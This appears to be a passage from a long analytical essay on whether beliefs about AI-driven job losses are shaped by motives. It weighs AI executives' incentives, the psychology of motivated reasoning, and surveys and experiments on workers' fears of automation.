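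Amodei's tone may have changed less than it seemed. In *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), a Bloomberg interview, he rejects the accusation of doom marketing and repeats his forecast for entry-level office jobs. Seconds later, he argues more hopefully that people can expand the 10% of a job that AI leaves them. Bloomberg published the interview on 10 June, but a photograph in Lichtenberg's July article shows that at least part of it was filmed on 30 April, five days before Amodei made the hopeful argument on stage with Jamie Dimon. Journalists treated that argument as a retreat. He apparently held both views at once, and how alarming he sounded depended on which one people quoted.

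The two companies also disagreed in public when both were expected to sell shares. Axios reported that in the same week of May, Altman was reassuring people while Anthropic's Chris Olah was warning of mass displacement. If an approaching share sale makes companies reassuring, Olah should not have given that warning. One could answer that warnings suit Anthropic because it presents itself as the responsible company. But the same motive would then explain both Anthropic's alarm and OpenAI's calm, and it could have explained the reverse just as easily.

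| | Reasons to play down job losses | Reasons to play them up |
|---|---|---|
| Office worker | Peace of mind, and a career worth continuing | A case for protection, and something to blame for lost work |
| AI company | Less public hostility and regulation | Its software looks as valuable as the wages it could replace |
| Academic economist | Past scepticism still looks right | The subject becomes more important and attracts more readers |

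The claim that executives say whatever suits them fits alarm and calm about AI equally well, so it can't explain why they express one rather than the other. It may well be true, but it is useful only if it specifies in advance what will suit them and when.

Olson's theory about audiences comes closest to doing this. It implies that executives should sound more alarming to corporate customers than to investors, and that companies with no share sale coming should have less reason to soften their message. The examples don't fit very well. Amodei gave his hopeful account at an Anthropic event, next to the head of a bank that could save a great deal on wages. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta has been on the stock market since 2012, has also said that AI could lead to more jobs. A few examples can't settle the question, but someone could test the theory by comparing a year of sales presentations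 with a year of investor meetings.

### When a source's interest should count

Alexander allows arguments from bias in a few cases, such as when the interest would surprise people, when someone can measure its effect, or when a less biased source is available. Adapted to forecasts about jobs, his advice suggests three conditions for trusting a claim less because of who makes it:

1. One could have said which way the interest pushes before hearing the claim.
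2. The claim depends on the source's word or judgement, because others can't check the evidence.
3. People without the interest, looking at similar evidence, reach a different conclusion.

When all three hold, the source's word should carry less weight, but it isn't evidence for the opposite. Suppose someone thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false. An independent expert would endorse it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false. After hearing the expert endorse it, that person should be 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%, confident that it is true. Now suppose the expert sells something that depends on the claim, and would endorse it 90% of the time if it were true and 80% if it were false. The endorsement should then raise confidence only from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%.

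A source who speaks against their own interest can provide stronger evidence than an independent one. If an expert would endorse an unwelcome claim 30% of the time when it was true and 5% of the time when it was false, their endorsement should raise a reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 86%.

Amodei's forecast that unemployment could reach 10–20% depends heavily on his judgement. The Axios report gave no calculation behind it, and he has seen unreleased models that outsiders can't test. It is hard to say which way his commercial interest might bias him, since fear may help to sell software but hurt the sale of shares. Karger and colleagues found that economists and accurate forecasters, who have less to gain, mostly expected a much smaller effect by 2030. His confidence should therefore move people only a little from those estimates. But his interest isn't evidence that unemployment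 will stay low, and the economists in that survey gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which they expected millions of jobs to be lost.

Doubters like to cite SIEPR's finding that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed fifth. The figures come from a public household survey and others can repeat the calculation, so there is no good reason to trust them less because Stanford economists might want office work to survive or want an important new problem to study. McCrory, whose employer sells AI, reached a similar conclusion from official data. A better objection is that unemployment rates leave out people who have stopped looking for work.

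## What studies show about motivated beliefs on AI and work

Psychologists have tested for decades whether motives change what people believe, mostly with beliefs about health, intelligence and politics. Studies of beliefs about AI and jobs are newer, and few of them can distinguish motivated belief from ignorance or honest disagreement.

### How wishes affect reasoning

The psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished between wanting the right answer, whatever it is, and wanting a particular answer. She argued that people who want a particular answer still try to be rational and find reasons that would persuade a neutral observer, but they search their memory mainly for reasons on one side without noticing. For example, a bookkeeper who wants her job to be safe may remember the three invoices a chatbot got wrong last month but not the forty it got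 right.

There are limits to what people can talk themselves into. Kunda describes an experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read studies of whether it deters crime, and found more fault with the methods of the study they disagreed with. But when they had read only one study and had not yet been given any criticisms of it, both sides moved towards its conclusion. People seem to accept unwelcome evidence when they can't find fault with it. Readers of news about AI and jobs nearly always can, because critics have published objections to most of the well-known studies.

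People also look harder at evidence they don't like. In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez had volunteers test themselves for a supposed enzyme deficiency, using a strip of paper that never changed colour. Volunteers who believed an unchanged strip meant illness took longer to accept the result than those who believed it meant good health, and more of them repeated the test. Decision Science News describes another of their experiments, in which volunteers judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him. They stopped after a few cards if they disliked him, but kept going if they liked him, hoping to find something good to say.

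Economists have asked what people gain from bending their beliefs like this. In *Mindful Economics*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) treat beliefs as having both benefits and drawbacks. A belief can be comforting or useful, as when confidence helps someone finish a difficult course. The drawback is that false beliefs lead to bad decisions, as when a translator who feels safe retrains too late.

Bénabou and Tirole describe three ways of protecting a belief. The first is to avoid information, which they call strategic ignorance. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, for example, refuse to be tested for it. The second is to explain away bad news. The third is to do things that seem to prove the belief, as when a sick person does something strenuous to show that nothing is wrong. The translator could refuse to try the latest models, attribute their good translations to easy texts, or turn down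 software to prove that she doesn't need it.

Bénabou and Tirole's theory also allows for people to exaggerate bad news to motivate themselves. A successful student may tell herself that the next exam will be much harder so that she studies. Similarly, a worker could exaggerate the threat from AI to make herself retrain. Education doesn't protect people from this kind of bias either. They cite experiments on climate change and gun control in which people who were good with numbers were more likely than others to rationalise, but less likely to do so on neutral questions.

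People may also have more at stake than their pay. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and found that a fifth of workers would turn down a guaranteed income of up to 120% of their salary to leave their job. Money alone would not remove these workers' motive to deny that AI threatens their job. However, workers who thought AI more likely to automate their job wanted less money to give it up. Jacobs can't tell which came first, but some people may cope with the threat by caring less about their job, without doubting that the threat is real.

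### Separating motive from other causes

Two people can read the same evidence, reason correctly and still disagree. Suppose one accountant thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will halve employment in her profession, and another thinks there is a 50% chance. Both then read about a result that is three times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false. The first should now be 25% confident and the second 75%, so the gap between them grows from 40 percentage points to 50.

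Now suppose the first accountant dislikes the result and treats it as only one and a half times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false. She ends up 14% confident, the same as an accountant who started at 5% and gave the result its full weight. Anyone who sees only the 14% can't tell which of them reasoned badly.

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) explains why this problem is so common. People usually already believe what they want to be true, so unwelcome evidence tends to be surprising as well. Even Ditto and Lopez's volunteers had a reason other than fear to repeat the test, because most people who feel healthy don't expect to be ill.

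One solution is to compare people who have a stake in the answer with people who don't but probably know as much. Kunda had men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the risk as serious. Among men, consumption made no difference. If the heavy consumers had doubted the article because they knew more about caffeine, the men who consumed a lot should have been sceptical too.

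Another solution is to measure wishes and expectations separately. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Celniker and Ditto asked people whether they supported a policy and whether they thought it worked. Participants then rated the methods of an invented study of the policy, some without knowing its findings. Both their wishes and their expectations biased the ratings.

A good test of denial about AI would combine these methods. Researchers could ask accountants and nurses what they expect AI to do to accounting jobs and what they hope it will do. Everyone would then read the same description of how a trial of accounting software was run, but a random half would read that the software did as well as a professional, and the rest that it failed. If accountants rated the trial's methods lower when the software succeeded, and nurses with the same expectations did not,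 a wish to keep accounting work would be a good explanation for the difference.

Even that test would not settle the question, because accountants' hopes may have shaped their expectations years earlier. People also disagree about what counts as bias. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that it can be rational to examine a surprising claim more closely than an expected one, provided the earlier beliefs have a sound basis. For example, an accountant who has seen three generations of software fail to replace her has some reason to examine claims about the fourth more closely.

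### Other people's jobs

Surveys regularly find that more people expect AI to harm workers in general than expect it to harm them personally. The Economic Innovation Group's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* reports that, of more than 1,500 American workers surveyed, 42% called AI a threat to the availability or quality of jobs, but only 24% called it a threat to their own career.

The gap was larger in a survey for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, described in *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Bracha, Hagler and Tang, 2026). In December 2025, about 10% of workers were worried about losing their own job to AI, twice the share a year earlier, but 60% expected AI to cause layoffs in their industry or shrink its workforce. In trade, manufacturing and transport, the figures were 3% and 65%.

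Most of these people could hold both beliefs without fooling themselves. Suppose every employer in an industry is about to dismiss one worker in ten. All the workers could correctly expect layoffs in the industry and correctly think that they will probably keep their own job. A survey would then show the largest possible gap between the two beliefs without anyone being wrong.

The questions also differed. Bracha and colleagues asked people whether they *worried* about their own job and what they *expected* for their industry. Someone who plans to retire next year may expect layoffs without worrying about them.

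Asking workers for probabilities would be more informative. If everyone estimated both their own chance of losing their job and the share of all workers who will lose theirs, the average personal risk should match the estimated share. If workers put their own risk at 10% on average but expected 30% of workers to lose their jobs, some of them would have to be wrong, though not necessarily because of wishful thinking. They might be right about themselves and too gloomy about everyone else, perhaps because they know their own job in detail and other people's only from the news.

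### Ford's test

George Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, tried to get round this problem. Nobody knows workers' true risk, so he looked instead at whether the gap changes as people use AI more. Ford, an economist at the Phoenix Center, a think tank in Washington, considered three explanations of the gap:

- **Salience:** people hear a lot about AI and the economy but can't picture what it would do to their own work. Using AI makes the personal effect easier to imagine, so the gap should shrink with use.
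- **Motivated reasoning:** people want to feel safe. Heavy users have seen AI fail and can use those failures to reassure themselves, so the gap should grow with use.
- **A fixed habit:** people tend to think that bad things happen to others, whatever they learn. The gap should then stay the same.

In a survey, the Pew Research Center asked American adults whether AI would have a major impact over the next twenty years on workers in general and on them personally. Ford used the answers of about 5,100 employed people and adjusted for age, income, industry and other characteristics. The table shows the share who expected a major impact on themselves.

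| Expects a major impact on workers in general | Light users of AI | Heavy users of AI |
|---|---|---|
| No | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| Yes | 48.7% | 59.1% |
| Difference | 40 points | 50 points |

Ford calls the difference the translation rate because it measures how strongly general concern is associated with personal concern. The rate was about 0.4 among light users of AI and 0.5 among heavy users, a statistically significant increase. He concludes that using AI makes the issue feel more personal and that the result is inconsistent with motivated reasoning.

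That conclusion is too strong. Pew ran the survey from 12 to 18 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, yet 35% of the workers counted as heavy users, meaning they used AI at least several times a day. Most of them must have been thinking of something other than chatbots, so their answers weren't based on months of watching a language model do their work.

A "major impact" can also be good. A programmer who looked forward to AI making her twice as productive would count as concerned, but she would have no motive to deny that effect.

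The biggest problem is that people chose how much to use AI. If those in denial practise strategic ignorance, they will mostly be light users. Suppose that 60% of people who face the question honestly expect a major personal impact, and that using AI doesn't change what they expect. If a fifth of light users are in denial and say AI won't affect them, only 48% of light users will expect a personal impact, compared with 60% of heavy users. These figures nearly match the table's, though in this example denial produces the whole difference.

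Ford acknowledges that people may use AI more because they already see a connection between it and their work. He also can't rule out that heavy users have more exposed jobs, because he could adjust only for broad industries. More than one of his explanations could be true at once. If salience raised the translation rate by 0.15 and motivated reasoning lowered it by 0.05, he would find the same rise of 0.10. His result still counts against the idea that familiarity with AI mainly gives people excuses to dismiss it.

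### Do people who use AI fear it more?

Hartley and colleagues have newer evidence and a better measure of use. They surveyed 25,146 American workers, including about 7,500 who used generative AI at work, in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, users saw a 25% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years and non-users saw an 18% chance, for an overall average of 20%. That overall average comes from far fewer than 25,146 people, because they asked non-users the question only in the last wave.

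The average of 20% is surprisingly high because a minority of very worried people raise it. More than half of non-users and 40% of users put their risk below 5%, while 10% of users put it above 50%. In another survey, by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2024, workers gave themselves a 13% chance of losing their job within a year for any reason, or about 24% over two years. An average of 20% would mean that AI alone accounts for most of that risk.

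Within broad occupational groups, and after adjusting for age, education, race and gender, people rated their chance of losing their job 3.2 percentage points higher for each extra ten hours a week they used AI. Nearly half of the less fearful users had AI help with writing, compared with a third of the more fearful ones, who were more likely to use it for programming or designing technology. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people who see AI do a central part of their job learn that it could replace them. They didn't assign AI use at random, so the link may also arise because worried people use AI more to keep up.

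These results are hard to reconcile with widespread denial among the people most at risk. Workers in more exposed occupations put their chance of losing their job to AI at 21%, compared with 16% in less exposed ones. If most of the more exposed workers were in denial, one would expect them to report less fear than other workers. Denial could still be lowering the 21% figure, since nobody knows what those workers would say if they had no wish to feel safe.

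Hartley and colleagues also say the fears are "not borne out" by what has happened to jobs. They used job advertisements up to February 2025 and a government household survey up to November 2025. For every ten percentage points of additional AI use predicted by an occupation's exposure score, advertisements fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations. This was not statistically significant, with a margin of error running from a fall of 8% to a rise of nearly 3%. The share of workers becoming unemployed each month rose by 0.14 points, which was also not statistically significant. The rise could have been as large as 0.37 points, about a third of the usual level of 1.1%.

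In one check, which used Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, advertisements instead fell by a statistically significant 11%. The researchers distrust this result because firms that are already cutting costs may push their staff to use AI, which would make AI look responsible for the cuts. That concern is sensible, but their conclusion that the null results hold with an alternative exposure measure is not true for advertisements.

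It is also too early to say whether the workers were wrong. They were predicting the next two years, and none made a prediction before 2025, so no prediction can be fully checked until 2027. Most of the advertisements in the study appeared before any worker made a prediction. Hartley and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether the workers foresaw job losses or misread their own experience with AI.

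By contrast, EIG found that workers who didn't use AI were 31 percentage points more likely than users to call it a threat to jobs in general, and 18 points more likely to call it a threat to their own career. EIG suggests that using AI may work like exposure therapy, by showing people AI's limits or how it can help them.

Both findings can be correct, because the two surveys asked different things. Hartley and colleagues asked for the probability of one event within two years. EIG set no time limit and asked people whether AI was a threat, an opportunity or roughly neutral, taking job satisfaction into account. A programmer might see a 25% chance of losing her job and a 75% chance of more interesting work, and call AI an opportunity. A shop assistant who has never used AI might put his own risk at 5% over two years but still see it as a long-term threat to his career.

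The two studies also defined users differently. EIG counted anyone who used AI at work or at home, which was 64% of its sample, while Hartley and colleagues counted only people who used it for their job. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays has less reason to feel replaceable than someone who uses one to write reports at work. People who dislike AI may also avoid it, in which case their worry leads them not to use it, rather than the other way around.

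The relationship may not be a straight line either. Bracha and colleagues asked workers who had some contact with AI whether they agreed that it had made them more productive. After adjusting for other characteristics, 21% of those who neither agreed nor disagreed feared for their job, compared with about 6% of those who strongly agreed and about 6% of those who strongly disagreed. Most of those who strongly disagreed had jobs in which AI had taken over no tasks. AI users could therefore look more worried than non-users in a survey where many users gave the neutral answer, and less worried in one where many strongly agreed.

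In the EIG survey, people who thought good jobs were hard to find, who disliked their career or who thought America no longer valued hard work were also much more likely to see AI as a threat. Such views accounted for nearly half of the differences in worry that the analysis could explain, while characteristics such as income, age and type of work accounted for about a sixth. A person's fear of AI may therefore reflect their general pessimism more than what AI could do to their job.

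### What happens when researchers give people new information

Surveys can't show whether people resist bad news, because everyone has already heard different news. Experiments can, by choosing at random who hears what.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Some read that experts expected AI to be able to replace people in many professions, including software engineering and nursing, by 2026. Others read the same forecast with the date 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no forecast. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), people who read any of the forecasts became slightly more worried on average, but their support for retraining or a basic income hardly changed. Of the three forecasts, only the one for 2060 raised worry by a statistically significant amount on its own.

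Motivated reasoning could explain this, since people might accept a danger that is decades away and reject one that could cost them next year's salary. But Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may simply have seemed more believable than 2026, which was less than three years away in March 2024. People had good reasons to doubt that machines would be ready to replace nurses that soon. The dates may also have made no difference, because an effect can be significant in one group and just miss significance in another.

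In *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023) found a pattern that looks even more like denial. In May and June 2022 they asked 3,012 German workers what share of their occupation's core tasks could already be done by machines, and compared the answers with official estimates. About two-thirds guessed too low. The error was largest in the most automatable occupations, where the typical guess was 30% and the typical official figure was 75%.

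Ignorance would produce the same pattern. Workers in highly automatable occupations gave much the same guesses as everyone else. If people have little idea of the true figure and guess around 25%, those whose true figure is 75% will be furthest off, whether or not they have anything to fear. Some workers may also have been more accurate than the experts, who judged each task from a list without doing the job. Brüll and colleagues surveyed German tax advisers, who mostly underestimated how automatable their assistants' work was as well as their own, which suggests a lack of information more than a wish to protect themselves.

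Lergetporer and colleagues then showed a random selection of workers the official figure for their occupation. These workers became slightly more concerned about their future. Those in the more automatable occupations also put their chance of taking further training 4.6 percentage points higher than the roughly 38% given by similar workers who had not seen the figure. People in denial should have dismissed the news, and on average these workers didn't. But the survey took place before ChatGPT came out, and saying that one might take a course is easier than taking it.

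A better test would compare how people react to good and bad news. About a fifth of the German workers had guessed too high, so the official figure was good news for them. If wishes affected their reasoning, they should have revised their guesses further towards it than people who had guessed too low by the same amount. That comparison would need a much larger survey, because Lergetporer and colleagues had too few participants even to tell whether people with bigger errors reacted more.

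In November 2025, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues showed about 2,000 British and American managers one of three two-minute videos (*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, 2025). One presented evidence that AI raises productivity, another presented evidence that it displaces workers, and a neutral one gave facts about AI companies. The productivity video had no clear effect on average, perhaps because most of the managers already liked AI. Managers who saw the displacement video were much less willing to adopt or recommend AI. About two-thirds of them scored below the neutral group's average, compared with the half expected if the video had no effect. The displacement group also planned to employ slightly fewer people.

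The managers who saw the displacement video also rated AI's benefits lower. That makes sense if they count their staff's welfare among the benefits, as they may. It could also be called motivated reasoning, because evidence that software can replace staff is, if anything, evidence that it works. Merritt and colleagues measured the managers' intentions, not the accuracy of their beliefs. If managers act on those intentions, warnings about job losses could slow the adoption of AI.

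The research closest to the charge of denial is Jiaqian Wang's *Defending Human Identity* (2026), which Wang presented at a psychology conference in Barcelona that May. Its ten studies examine the zero-sum belief that whatever AI gains, humans lose. Wang reports that this belief makes people feel that AI threatens human identity, and that they respond by denying AI's competence and refusing to identify with it. The effect was stronger when AI was better than people at a task and weaker when the task was dangerous.

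If these results hold up, some people deny AI's abilities most when those abilities are greatest, which ignorance alone wouldn't easily explain. But the conference abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so readers can't tell whether the effect is large enough to matter. The threat in these studies is to people's sense of what makes humans special. Like the threat Rosenberg describes, it doesn't depend on having a job to lose.

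### Economists, journalists and AI company staff

None of these studies tested economists, journalists or AI company employees, the groups whose motives commentators argue about most. The results for ordinary workers may not apply to them. Economists know the evidence better, but that knowledge also gives them more ways to explain away a result they dislike.

Kunda reports that people who expect to justify their judgements to others reason more carefully, but only if they know this before they see the evidence. Forecasters who know that someone will score their predictions might therefore reason more carefully than columnists or chief executives whose old forecasts nobody checks.

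Researchers could give economists and AI company staff the same test as the accountants and nurses, randomly switching the result of the trial. They would first have to ask which result each person prefers, because people in the same job can have reasons to hope for either.
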